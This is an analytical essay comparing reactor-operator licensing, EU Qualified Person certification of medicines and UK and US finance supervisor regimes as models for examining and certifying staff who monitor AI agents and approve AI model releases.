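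Luck also matters on a paper of only 25 questions. If a candidate would answer a proportion *p* of all possible questions correctly, the standard error of the score on *n* randomly drawn questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 25 questions and a true level of 70%, this is √(0.21/25), or about 9 percentage points, and for 100 questions and a true level of 80%, it is √(0.16/100), or 4 points. The score used for the senior floor therefore has more than twice the standard error of the overall mark.

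Under the same assumptions, a candidate whose true level is exactly 70% has about a 51% chance of getting at least 18 senior questions right. Someone at 60%, who ought to fail, reaches that score about 15% of the time, and someone at 80% falls short about 11% of the time. The real error rates should be slightly lower, because examiners spread the questions across topics. Guessing has the opposite effect, since someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest can expect to score 70%.

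The NRC's chief examiner independently regrades borderline exams, which for the full exam are those scoring between 78% and 82% overall or between 66% and 74% on the senior part. Regrading catches marking mistakes but doesn't correct for an unlucky draw of topics. Halving the sampling error would take four times as many questions, and a paper of 100 senior questions would last 12 hours at the current time allowance per question. A short written test for release approvers would have just as much sampling error. The NRC relies less on the written paper by also watching candidates work.

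### The simulator

The operating test has two parts. In the first, candidates complete individual tasks during a walkthrough of the plant and control room, and must do at least 80% of them satisfactorily. People applying for an operator licence, or directly for a senior licence, do 15 tasks, while operators upgrading to a senior licence do 10. In the second, candidates work as a crew in a simulator, usually a replica of their own control room, while examiners introduce faults.

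Examiners grade an operator on four competencies in the simulator: diagnosing what has happened, following procedures and technical specifications, handling the controls, and communicating. They grade a senior operator on six, treating technical specifications as a separate competency and adding directing the shift.

The grade for directing the shift has four components. Timely and decisive action counts for 30%, as does keeping an overview while giving the crew an appropriate amount of direction. Asking for and using the crew's feedback counts for 20%, as does ensuring that the crew carries out the right actions in time. A candidate starts with 3 points on each component and loses 1 for an ordinary error, 2 for a significant one (such as causing an avoidable automatic shutdown) and 3 for failing a critical task. The weighted grade must exceed 1.8.

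Suppose a candidate makes one ordinary error in decisive action, one significant error in oversight and one ordinary error in seeking feedback. The grade is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.9, which is just enough to pass. If the oversight error had been critical, the grade would have been 1.6 and the candidate would have failed. Anyone who fails two critical tasks fails the simulator test whatever their grades.

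The feedback component addresses the authority gradient by having NRC examiners observe and score a supervisor's willingness to hear junior colleagues' doubts, which matters for any group that approves a release. But feedback carries little weight. A supervisor who lost all 3 points for it and did everything else perfectly would still get a grade of 2.4 for directing the shift.

Examiners count a candidate's error against them even when a colleague corrects it. This keeps a weak candidate from passing because the rest of the crew is strong. In real operation, though, a crew's ability to catch its members' mistakes helps protect the plant, and individual grades only partly measure that ability.

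Examiners can depart from the result that a candidate's grades would normally give. They can recommend failing a candidate who made one error with serious safety consequences, or pass one who made several harmless errors. The examiner must justify the exception, and the regional office must get written agreement from the NRC's operator licensing programme. These requirements make it hard for examiners to favour a candidate quietly.

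### Keeping the licence

A licence lasts six years. During that time, Part 55 requires holders to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. A holder who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming the job. Holders must also have a medical examination every two years.

Requalification runs in cycles of no more than 24 months. In each cycle, the licence holder completes the plant's training programme and passes a comprehensive written exam. The holder also takes an operating test every year. To renew the licence, the NRC must also find that the person has performed satisfactorily and that the plant still needs a licensed person in that position. It considers past violations and reprimands, so a good exam score cannot make up for a bad record.

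Operators at an AI company could follow a similar pattern, because they review alerts regularly and their employer can count the hours. A release approver who considers a handful of models a year does this work too rarely to match seven shifts a quarter, and would have to practise on past or invented cases.

### Reactors that have no catalogue

The exams described so far depend on catalogues for familiar reactor types. Companies now want to build reactors that use other coolants and fuels and need less from their operators. The NRC's new Part 53 provides a licensing route for such plants, and the NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026) gives staff interim guidance on judging the exams companies propose. The agency expects these exams to be smaller than those for existing plants.

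A company first analyses the jobs at its plant and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities that each task needs. The list must include safety features that work automatically or passively, along with anything operators must do to back them up. Without this requirement, designers might leave out the systems that staff would understand least when they failed.

The company then decides which entries to test. One accepted method is a criticality analysis, in which experts rate each task, often on a five- or seven-point scale, for factors such as frequency, difficulty, importance and risk. Frequency alone would be a poor guide because people seldom perform the tasks that matter most in an emergency. A company that sets a cut-off must document its reasons and list the tasks it excludes.

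The next step is a test plan that pairs each task with a way of measuring it. Written questions work for knowledge, while skills that an examiner needs to see are better tested in a simulator or the real workplace. An instructional designer, an organisational psychologist or a human factors specialist must judge whether each method fits. The company must also record any knowledge and abilities that the tests don't cover. Question writers should produce more questions than they need and, ideally, try them on people similar to the eventual candidates.

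Topic selection is looser than at existing plants. The NRC considers it usually impractical to sample a whole job truly at random and asks for a systematic, "quasi-random" procedure with a written rationale. If the subject is small enough to test in full every time, the company must explain how it will stop candidates from predicting the exam. The exam must cover seven areas unless the company can justify leaving one out: reactor theory and thermodynamics, plant systems, control of the reaction, radiation safety, normal and emergency operations, the terms of the plant's licence, and technical specifications.

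The company must then show that the exam measures what the job requires, and it mainly does so by having experts compare the two. The most direct check would be to hire every applicant, including those who failed the exam, and see who performed badly. The NRC rules this out because it would put people who were likely to fail at the job in charge of a reactor. Other occupations therefore provide better evidence of whether exam scores predict good work.

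Part 53 is the closest nuclear parallel to an AI company's position, because the company would also have to write an exam without an established catalogue. The process requires a defined job and experts who understand it, not decades of operating experience, so a company could start on the operators' list straight away. But examiners can look up the physics that governs even an unfamiliar reactor, and it is less clear that AI safety has a comparable foundation.

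The guidance also provides for a third kind of licence holder, the "generally licensed reactor operator". It groups this role with the senior operator's when listing administrative responsibilities, including the plant's operating limits and the choice of procedure. So the division between operators and senior operators depends on how a plant assigns decisions. If one person at an AI company both watches the agents and decides when to stop them, separate exams for operators and supervisors might make little sense.

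### Who decides to restart

A senior operator directs a shift, whereas a release approver would be closer to the executive who decides that a reactor should return to power after a long shutdown. Part 55 requires a licence for manipulating the controls and for directing those who do. The executive can therefore weigh the engineering reports and authorise a restart without a licence, but would need a senior licence to tell operators how to work the controls.

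The people who carry out a reactor restart must pass an operating test. It samples from items that include the procedures before start-up and the use of the controls to take a reactor from shutdown to its intended power. The two-tier exam is therefore good evidence for testing shift supervisors on more topics than operators, but it cannot show that approvers need a separate test.

Part of the senior exam does cover approval. Candidates may have to answer questions about how a plant approves a release of radioactive gas or liquid, how it authorises a worker to exceed normal radiation limits in an emergency, and how it decides whether a proposed change to the plant needs further evaluation. The operating test can cover a senior's responsibility to decide whether to activate the emergency plan. These decisions have established procedures, and many have numerical criteria, so an examiner can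 mark an answer right or wrong. OpenAI asks a release approver for "holistic judgment", for which an examiner would have no comparable set of right answers.

The official who grants the licences, a regional administrator or a designee, resembles a release approver more closely than anyone in the control room does. This official reads a file that others have prepared and signs for the result. NUREG-1021 requires the designee to be at least a branch chief and otherwise controls the decision through procedure. The official must review each candidate's results independently. If the file does not seem to support the examiners' recommendation, the official must discuss the disagreement with them, and any decision to overturn the recommendation needs a written explanation. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive can approve a model without the Safety Advisory Group's participation.

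## The person who certifies a medicine batch or an aircraft design

In the European Union, no batch of medicine may be sold until a Qualified Person certifies that the company made and checked it as the law requires. The role is similar to that of the NRC regional official who signs for reactor operators, except that the Qualified Person works for the manufacturer. The decision relies on other people's records and releases a product to the public, so it resembles the decision to release an AI model more than a shift supervisor's decisions do.

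### A degree, twelve subjects and two years of testing

*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets the qualifications for certifying a medicine batch. A candidate needs a university degree, normally of at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover at least twelve subjects. Five are branches of chemistry, including biochemistry. The others are physics, physiology, microbiology, pharmacology, pharmaceutical technology, toxicology and pharmacognosy, which is the study of medicinal substances from plants and animals.

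The candidate also needs at least two years' experience analysing medicines and testing their quality at authorised manufacturers. A five-year degree can reduce this minimum to one year, and a six-year degree to six months.

The directive sets no exam for the role itself. Universities examine candidates, often long before they certify anything, and the list of subjects is the closest the directive comes to defining a body of knowledge. If a candidate's degree doesn't cover every subject on the list, the national authority must make sure the candidate provides evidence of adequate knowledge.

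The United Kingdom kept the role when it left the EU and tests candidates more directly. Professional bodies for pharmacy, chemistry and biology jointly assess candidates against a published study guide and interview them. The interview can show how a candidate would approach a decision, which a degree certificate can't. For example, an interviewer can describe a batch with a suspicious test result, ask what the candidate would want to know before signing, then change one fact and ask again.

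What someone learned for a degree also goes out of date. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the certification part of the EU's manufacturing guide, Qualified Persons should be able to prove continuous training in the type of product, the production processes, technical advances and changes to manufacturing rules. They must also know in detail the steps for which they take responsibility. These requirements partly substitute for requalification, but without a periodic test there is no score to show who has fallen behind.

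The EU is now replacing the directive. In November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of the EU's around twenty-year-old pharmaceutical rules, as The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* reported. Many of the new provisions will apply only 24 months after official publication, according to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), so the existing qualifications may well stay in force until the end of 2028 or later.

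The reform moves the qualifications into an annex. A draft from the Council of the EU (2025) shows some changes that negotiators considered. It mentions biotechnology, biomedical engineering and chemical engineering as acceptable degrees, and experience of supply chains and quality systems as well as laboratory testing. It would also require the company and the Qualified Person to ensure that the person's experience suits the types of product he or she certifies. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a trade article on the provisional deal, concludes that the new conditions "do not bring a real relief".

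Biotechnology was a large part of the industry well before 2025. A law listing the subjects that an AI release approver must have studied could become outdated much faster. A regulator or professional body could revise a study guide like the British one without waiting for a new law.

### What production staff need

Annex 16 is much less specific about the people who make and test the medicine. The Qualified Person must ensure that "personnel are trained and qualified as appropriate" and that appropriate staff have endorsed the records. Under the annex, the manufacturer decides what training and qualifications are appropriate for someone who runs a tablet press.

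The law therefore holds the certifier to a much higher standard than the operators, as some people would want for AI. That standard requires more education and experience rather than a harder version of the operators' test. The law also leaves operators' competence almost entirely to their employer, whereas the two-tier reactor exam covers both levels. Relying on the employer is easier to justify in a factory, where a bad batch can wait in quarantine during an investigation, than in a control room. An AI operator who reviews a live alert is in a similar position to a control-room operator, even if the approver's job resembles the Qualified Person's.

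### Three personal duties and twenty-one others

Annex 16 requires a Qualified Person to ensure three things personally before certifying a batch, and none of them takes much scientific knowledge. The manufacturer's licence must permit the certification, the company must have met any extra requirements of national law, and a register must record the certificate.

The annex then lists 21 further points, including the source of the raw materials, the completion of audits, the results of tests on the finished product, the effect of any change in manufacturing, and the state of any investigation or recall. The Qualified Person is responsible for ensuring all of them but may delegate the tasks to trained staff or outside parties. The European Commission accepts that the Qualified Person must rely on the company's quality system, and asks for continuing assurance that this reliance "is well founded".

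Judging that assurance takes most of the skill. Suppose the certifier receives a statement on each of the 21 points, and each statement has a 99.5% chance of being correct, independently of the others. All 21 will be correct for only about 90% of batches (0.995²¹). Most of the errors would be harmless, but the certifier cannot repeat every check and so has to know which statements are least reliable and which would matter most if false.

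The person who approves an AI model's release depends on other people in the same way. A test for that person could present a file of 21 statements, a few of them weakly supported, and ask which ones to check first. A test of technical facts would not measure this skill.

Under the annex, a Qualified Person may also rely on a third party's audit, but must ensure that somebody has assessed and approved the audit report in writing. If the audited work could critically affect the product's quality, the Qualified Person should know the audit's outcome before signing. The same rule at an AI company would prevent an approver from releasing a model before receiving an external assessor's most important findings.

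### One batch

Suppose a company makes a batch of 500 mg paracetamol tablets at one plant in the EU and packs it at another. The medicine's marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's permission to sell it, describes the manufacturing process and sets the specification for the finished tablets. In this invented example, the tablets' average paracetamol content must be between 475 and 525 mg.

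A Qualified Person at the first plant signs a confirmation that the plant's work followed good manufacturing practice and the written agreement between the plants. A second Qualified Person, who will certify the whole batch, reads the confirmation, the production records and the test results. The average content is 496 mg, which is well within the limits.

The records also show that a dryer ran five degrees too hot for twenty minutes, outside the process described in the authorisation. Annex 16 allows a Qualified Person to consider certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation like this, provided the medicine still meets its registered specifications. The company must investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause, which here is a faulty temperature sensor. It must assess the possible effect on quality, safety and effectiveness and find it negligible. It must also consider adding the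 batch to its stability programme, which tests stored samples over time to see whether the medicine lasts as long as it should.

The exception applies only when the specifications are met. If the average had been 470 mg, the exception would not have applied, and nobody would need to debate whether 470 mg is nearly as good as 475 mg.

A batch can pass the sample tests and still contain damaged tablets. If the overheating damaged one tablet in a hundred, a random sample of 20 would miss the damage about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). This is why the annex requires the certifier to check how the company made the batch as well as the sample's results. AI evaluations have the same weakness when a dangerous behaviour is rare, and an approver who asks only for the score will usually miss that behaviour.

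The second Qualified Person enters the certification in the register once satisfied with the investigation. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. Before certification, the batch has to stay at the plant or travel under quarantine to another approved site. Physical separation or validated software should keep it out of saleable stock.

The template certificate in the annex states that all the manufacturing stages were "in full compliance" with the rules, and has no space for deviations. A customer who saw this batch's certificate would learn nothing about the dryer, though an inspector could find the reasoning in the company's records. A release certificate for an AI model would be more useful if it listed the problems the approver knowingly accepted, since outsiders have few other ways to learn of them.

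### When the tested sample is not the product

Certifying imported medicines, like approving AI models, raises the question of whether to rely on tests that someone else ran. Unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country, an imported batch must be fully analysed in a member state before it is certified, regardless of what tests the foreign plant ran.

The importer may take the samples at the foreign plant, but only with a documented technical justification, which requires an audit of the plant and a scientific study of whether the samples still represent the batch after its journey. The study must compare samples taken before shipment with samples taken after arrival, and the importer must keep testing some arrivals at random. The importer must treat any unexpected result as a potential quality defect and notify the authority.

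An AI company that evaluates an early version of a model and releases a later one needs similar evidence. Further training, a new system prompt or access to more tools could change the model's behaviour between the test and the release. An approver could ask the company to repeat selected tests on the final version and compare the results with the earlier ones. An exam could easily test whether approvers know when to ask for this.

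### Several signatures on one product

Qualified Persons can share responsibility for a batch. Each one who confirms a stage of manufacture takes responsibility for that stage, and the person who certifies the finished batch may take these confirmations into account. They must all agree on a document setting out who is responsible for what, including who assesses the impact of a deviation. However many sites contribute, the final certifier must ensure that all necessary steps are complete.

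This is one way to avoid the difficulty of certifying a committee. One specialist could confirm the evidence on cyberattack and another the evidence on biological weapons, each holding an individual certificate, and a release approver could sign for the whole. The approver would need to know enough about each field to notice when the specialists' conclusions conflict or when neither has covered a risk.

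Assigning responsibility for deviations may be the most useful part. Without it, the cyber specialist could assume the approver was considering an odd test result, while the approver assumed the specialist had dismissed it.

The arrangement also depends on how much one person can oversee. The EU reform covers medicines that companies partly make or test at small decentralised sites, for which a Qualified Person at a central site is responsible. The Council's draft requires the central site's resources to be proportionate to the number and activity of the decentralised sites. An AI company could satisfy the letter of a competence rule by having one certified person approve every internal deployment, but that person might have no time to read the files.

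### No specification for a new model

A Qualified Person checks that a batch of medicine matches what the regulator approved. The regulator, not the Qualified Person, decided that the medicine was safe enough to sell when it granted the marketing authorisation. Even the judgement about the overheated dryer was made within limits that somebody else had set.

A new frontier model does not come with a marketing authorisation, as a medicine does. Its developer both writes the safety framework and decides whether the model satisfies it. For medicines, the EU leaves the equivalent decision to regulators and scientific committees, not to one employee of the manufacturer. A Qualified Person's certificate would therefore be a poor template for approving the first release of a much more capable system.

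Certification fits smaller decisions better. Suppose a company has approved a model for internal research provided that monitoring is working, the model has no access to the open internet, and staff can stop it within a set time. A certifier could check each later deployment against those conditions, much as a Qualified Person checks a batch. Any unexpected departure would need an investigation, and a change to the conditions would go back to whoever set them. OpenAI's safety cases for individual research jobs would suit this approach if most jobs resemble earlier ones.

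A product that passes the checks is only as safe as the specification it was checked against. In medicine, a separate authority examines the specification before the first batch goes on sale. An AI company that wrote the conditions and also employed the certifier would have to persuade outsiders that both were sound.

### Competence and independence

A Qualified Person needs to be able to tell whether the evidence supports a signature (competence) and to be free to withhold the signature when it does not (independence). The EU's rules cover competence in much more detail than independence.

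A manufacturer must have the services of at least one Qualified Person, whom it chooses and pays. An individual who holds the manufacturing licence and meets the conditions may take on the role personally. The directive makes the Qualified Person responsible for each batch "without prejudice to his relationship" with the licence holder, so working for the manufacturer does not excuse certifying a bad batch. But the articles that create the role do not specifically protect the Qualified Person from dismissal for refusing to certify one.

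The certifier has a veto, because the company cannot sell the batch without a certificate. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The veto is weaker if the company employs several Qualified Persons, since managers can take a rejected batch to another one. The register shows who certified each batch, but the annex does not require it to show who refused. An AI company could fix this by permanently recording every refusal and sending the record to the board.

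The other support is the threat of personal consequences. Making one person individually responsible gives the authorities quick recourse if something goes wrong with a batch, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*. Member states must enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may allow temporary suspension as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Under the Council's draft, a suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, which should stop somebody suspended over conduct at one plant from continuing at another.

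Whether the threat of suspension works depends on what the employer can threaten in return. Suppose a Qualified Person thinks there is a 30% chance that a batch is defective and a 50% chance that the authorities would trace a defect back to the certificate. If suspension would cost a year's salary, signing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.5 × 12, or 1.8 months' pay. A purely selfish person would refuse to sign if refusing meant losing a bonus worth one month's pay, but would sign if it meant losing the job and six months' income. Many people would refuse anyway out of conscience, but a better exam would not help, because the certifier's estimate of the risk is the same in both cases.

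Staying independent would be harder for someone approving an aircraft design than for someone certifying a medicine batch. The approver has to judge whether a design that no airline has yet flown meets general safety requirements, and the approved design becomes the standard against which inspectors check each later aircraft. The manufacturer's engineers often know the design best, which is the practical argument for letting them approve parts of it. But they would be judging their colleagues' work while their managers waited to sell the aircraft.

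A Qualified Person who refuses a batch at 470 mg can point to a number, and a manager who overrules the refusal is plainly breaking the rules. An engineer who believes that a warning would give pilots too little time to react may have only an argument, which managers can dispute in good faith or counter by finding another competent engineer who disagrees. The outcome depends more on who can overrule the signatory when the standard is less precise, so signatories most need independence when their decisions are hardest to examine.

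Release approvers at AI companies are in the engineer's position. A specialist who confirms part of the evidence could have some protection, such as a fixed term, pay that does not depend on the launch date, and a right to take a disagreement to the board. It seems harder to protect a chief executive, who is responsible for the company's commercial success, from commercial pressure. Lawmakers have begun to write independence rules for AI auditors, but they could not simply extend those rules to chief executives. An exam might show that a chief executive understands a safety case, but somebody else would still need the power to stop the release.

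## Vetting and examining supervisors in finance, and what exam scores predict

A bank in the United Kingdom cannot appoint a chief executive until a regulator has approved that person for the job, though the regulator sets no written exam. At American securities firms, supervisors must pass an exam on supervision as well as the exams required of the staff they oversee. A large study of American finance examined whether the content of an exam changes how people behave after passing it.

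### Approval by name

The British system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, began in 2016, when public confidence in financial regulation was still low after the financial crisis. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

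A firm first identifies which of its jobs are "senior management functions", such as chief executive, chair or chief risk officer. It then decides whether its candidate is "fit and proper", using references from previous employers and, for outside candidates, a criminal records check. The firm sends the regulator an application with a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager will be accountable for. The regulator has three months to decide. The FCA met that deadline for 99.7% of applications in its most recent quarterly figures, which don't measure how well it judges candidates.

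Firms sometimes need a stand-in for a senior manager before the regulator can approve anyone. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) introduced a rule in April that gives a firm 12 weeks to apply for approval and lets the stand-in stay in the job until the regulator decides. Previously the firm had to obtain approval within 12 weeks. An AI company would need a similar rule in case its release approver resigned shortly before a launch, but the stand-in could then release a model before any regulator had considered whether they were fit to do so.

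The statement of responsibilities would be useful at an AI company even without the rest of the regime. OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone else to make a release decision. Under a British-style rule, the company would have to name that person in advance and record the risks he or she was accepting on its behalf. Investigators would then know whom to question if a release went wrong.

The British government also plans to let firms apply to have someone approved for a limited time or with conditions. Regulators can already grant such approvals, but they seldom do, because firms can't ask for them directly and the formal notices involved carry a stigma, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). A conditional approval would suit an AI executive who understood cyber risks well but knew little about biological ones.

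### A certificate from the employer

Some staff below the senior managers have jobs that could still cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. Every year, their employer, rather than the regulator, must assess whether each of them is fit and proper and issue a certificate. A third set of requirements, the conduct rules, covers basic standards of behaviour for almost everyone at the firm.

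The annual certificate is part certification and part licence, because the employer grants it but the law requires it. An AI company legally required to certify its own operators would have the same arrangement.

In 2025 the Treasury asked whether Parliament should stop requiring certification, and most respondents said yes. Firms with many certified staff described doing thousands of individual assessments a year, which took up line managers' and compliance departments' time. Several said the certificate had become a formality that added little to what they already recorded. A small minority of respondents said certification makes staff below the most senior level feel individually accountable, and some of them feared that standards would diverge without it, particularly at smaller firms.

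The Treasury received only 58 responses, and most of the organisations it lists are regulated firms or their trade associations. These firms know how much work certification takes, but they are less reliable on whether it prevents misconduct, because they pay for the work while their customers bear part of the harm. Still, the complaint that certificates became a formality is plausible. Nobody has to pass anything new to have a certificate renewed, and a manager who has worked with someone all year has little reason to investigate that person again.

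### What Britain plans to keep

The first reforms mostly reduced paperwork. Since April 2026 a firm can certify people by email and as part of their annual appraisal. Since July it no longer has to give one person overlapping certificates, which affects about 15% of certified roles. TheCityUK, an industry body, had objected in its submission *Our response to the HM Treasury, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)* (2025) that the change would not save 15% of the cost.

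On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed much larger changes, which would abolish certification and let firms fill some senior posts without prior approval. The table is based on National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) and applies to banks, insurers and the larger investment firms.

| Role | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, chair, heads of finance and risk | Regulator approves | Regulator approves |
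| Head of operations | Regulator approves | Regulator approves, with a review after two years |
| Head of internal audit; chairs of the risk, audit and remuneration committees | Regulator approves | Firm checks the person and notifies the regulator |
| Other staff who could cause significant harm | Firm certifies every year | No certificate, but the firm must still employ suitable people |

The regulators kept approval for the head of operations because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents. For staff who lose their certificates, the FCA would rely on existing rules, under which a firm checks people's honesty and competence when it appoints them and whenever it later has reason to. The PRA would still expect banks and insurers to take reasonable steps to fill those roles with people of good repute.

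Much of the case for abolition is about money. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the proposals would cut this by about 53%. Ending certification accounts for £133 million of the saving, more than half. The regime covers around 139,000 people, so certification costs a little under £1,000 per person per year.

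If the proposals are adopted, Britain will vet the people at the top closely and leave employers to vet nearly everyone else, as the EU does in medicine. This gives some support to setting stricter requirements for approvers than for operators. But certification offered the largest saving partly because it covers so many people, so the size of the saving does not show that their mistakes matter less.

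The roles in the middle of the table are more troubling, because an audit head or risk committee chair is there partly to challenge the chief executive, and firms could fill these posts without approval. Lawyers have warned that the change could allow bad appointments, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. In the Treasury's consultation, a minority of respondents worried that firms would appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, for example from a group's headquarters.

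The regulators could still insist on approving an appointment if they had serious concerns about how a firm was run, but this helps only if they learn of the problem in time. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) describes them as willing to lighten the burden even where they recognise that risk may increase. At an AI company, the equivalent posts would include the chair of an internal safety committee. If a regulator vetted the chief executive but not the chair, the chief executive could choose an undemanding chair.

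The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June, as Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports. The regulators also need Parliament to pass the Financial Services and Markets Bill. Until the rules change, firms must comply with the current regime in full.

### The American supervisor's exam

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body for securities firms, tests both representatives, who deal in securities, and principals, who supervise them. The main exam for principals is the Series 24.

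According to FINRA's *Series 24* page, someone who passes the Series 24 must also pass two other exams to qualify as a supervisor: the Securities Industry Essentials, which covers the basics of the industry, and an exam for representatives in a particular line of work. The representatives' exam determines what the person may supervise. Someone who has passed the Series 7, the general representatives' exam, becomes a General Securities Principal, while someone who has passed the Series 79, for investment bankers, becomes an Investment Banking Principal. The exception is a supervisory analyst, who can become a Research Principal by combining the Series 24 with the Series 16. Candidates also need a member firm to sponsor them, much as reactor operators need their employer to request the exam.

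The Series 24 exam has 150 multiple-choice questions, a time limit of three hours and 45 minutes, and a pass mark of 70%, according to Kaplan Financial's *Series 24 Exam Details*. Mometrix's *Series 24 Exam Questions* describes the pass mark more precisely as a scaled score of 70. Scaling adjusts for differences in difficulty between versions of the exam, so passing may not require exactly 105 correct answers.

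FINRA organises the questions around five parts of a principal's job:

- registering the firm and managing its personnel
- the firm's general activities
- dealings with retail and institutional customers
- trading and market making
- investment banking and research

Each of these is a kind of supervision. FINRA adjusted the number of questions on each part to reflect the key tasks of a General Securities Principal. As in the reactor exam, the supervisor's test is harder mainly because it covers additional work. But finance tests that work in a separate exam, so strong knowledge of the representative's job cannot compensate for weak knowledge of supervision.

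An AI company could copy this structure. Everyone would take a short common exam, then one for their specialty, such as monitoring agents or testing for biological risks. Supervisors would then take a shared exam on handling alerts, workloads and disagreements. Someone who had only monitored agents would also have to pass the biological risk exam before supervising the people who test for those risks.

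The Series 24 allows 90 seconds per question, while the full reactor exam for supervisors allows more than five minutes. A candidate can recall a rule or apply it to a simple situation in 90 seconds, but would struggle to find the weak step in a long safety case in that time. So FINRA's format would suit the AI company's common exam better than a test for release approvers.

FINRA also tries out new questions on candidates before the questions affect anyone's result. According to its *Series 7* page, each candidate answers five unscored questions, down from ten before October 2025. Such trials would help in a field where questions go out of date quickly, but they need many candidates. If 80% of all candidates would answer a question correctly, a trial with 400 people estimates that proportion with a standard error of 2 percentage points. With 12 people, the standard error is about 12 points,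 too large to tell an easy question from a hard one.

### Ethics questions and later misconduct

In 2010 the exam that qualifies people as investment advisers shifted toward technical material and away from rules and ethics. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) uses this change to study whether an exam's content affects later conduct.

Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019) describes a study with data on nearly 1.2 million investment advisers and financial representatives. The study compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of an exam. Those who had passed the version with more material on rules and ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct.

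This comparison is better than asking whether people with high scores behave well, because two advisers in the same office have the same managers and face the same local enforcement. The exam's designers, rather than the advisers, also decided how much ethics everyone taking it at the time had to study, although a candidate could have hurried to take the old version or waited for the new one. Kowaleski and colleagues considered this and concluded that selection into the qualification did not fully explain the result.

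Some doubt remains about the exam's effect because people who passed the old version generally entered the business earlier. The researchers had to separate that effect from anything else that changed for recruits around 2010, soon after the financial crisis. They could also count only misconduct that was discovered and recorded, and an adviser who knows the rules well might break them less often or just be better at hiding it.

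The size of the benefit depends on how common misconduct is. If 4 in 100 advisers with less ethics training committed misconduct, a reduction of one-fourth would lower that to 3 in 100. If the starting rate were 4 in 1,000, the same reduction would prevent one case per 1,000 advisers.

The exam seems to have changed what advisers considered acceptable, so awareness of specific rules does not fully explain its effect. In MIT Sloan's account of the work, Sutherland suggests that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and find misconduct psychologically harder.

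This matters for the selfish Qualified Person, who would sign for a doubtful batch because the expected cost of signing, 1.8 months' pay, is less than the six months' income they would lose by refusing. If training made a wrongful signature feel as bad as losing a further 4.2 months' pay or more, that person would have no reason to sign. The American result suggests that training can have some such effect, but not that the effect would be large enough to outweigh the threat of losing six months' income.

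Kowaleski and colleagues also found that advisers who had passed the exam version with more ethics content were more likely to leave employers hit by scandal. That may be good for the adviser and for future clients. At an AI company it would also have a drawback, because a release approver who resigns in protest makes room for someone more willing to sign off.

Britain, by contrast, is moving to relax its rules on training. Firms must currently by law take all reasonable steps to ensure that staff understand the conduct rules and how they apply to their work. The Bill would remove this duty, and the FCA would require firms only to tell staff which rules apply to them and what happens if they break them. If the American finding applies in Britain, training does more than make staff aware of the rules. However, studying for an exam that decides whether you can work is very different from taking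 a firm's annual course, so the study is weak evidence about such courses.

The 2010 change altered the exam's content but kept the same pass mark. It is therefore evidence for asking people about the right things, but there is no evidence here that raising the pass mark on the same questions would have reduced misconduct.

### The people researchers never see

People who fail a compulsory exam don't get the job, so most studies of exam scores can compare only those who passed. This makes a good exam look less predictive than it is. The adviser study partly avoids this problem.

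Suppose that exam scores and later performance have a correlation of *r* among all candidates, and that both follow a normal distribution. Among those who pass, the correlation falls to

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those who pass divided by the spread among all candidates. If half of the candidates pass, *u* is about 0.60, and a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33. If only the top 5% pass, it falls to 0.21. The exam is equally informative about the original candidates in every case. A researcher who studied only a highly selected group, such as senior executives, could easily conclude that it measured nothing useful.

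High scores may also reflect something other than what the exam is supposed to test. In medicine, researchers can compare doctors' licensing scores with later complaints or patient deaths, which are closer to the harm that a licence is meant to prevent. But a doctor with high scores may be generally able and hard-working, and may have gone on to a hospital with better nurses and equipment. Adjusting for how ill the patients were only partly corrects for this. Complaints are also biased, since patients may forgive a friendly doctor's mistake and complain about a brusque doctor who treated them correctly.

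If general ability explains the association, an AI safety exam might add little to what a company already knows from a candidate's degree and career. Researchers could test whether the exam still predicts performance among people with similar degrees and experience. They could also change the exam's content and see whether behaviour changes, as happened with the adviser exam. General ability cannot easily explain a difference between two similar groups who studied different material.

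Even if exam scores do predict performance, it doesn't follow that a higher pass mark would help much. Suppose 1,000 people passed with a score of 70 or more. The 100 who scored below 75 each have a 4% chance of a serious error each year, and the other 900 each have a 3% chance, so the group makes an average of 31 serious errors a year. If the examiners raise the pass mark to 75 and the employer replaces the 100 with people as good as the rest, the average falls to 30. That is a reduction of only about 3%, even though the people replaced had an error rate one-third higher than the rest.

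The employer also has to find the replacements. If it can't, the remaining 900 will each have more work, and tired people make more mistakes. For operators who review alerts, those mistakes could easily cancel the benefit.

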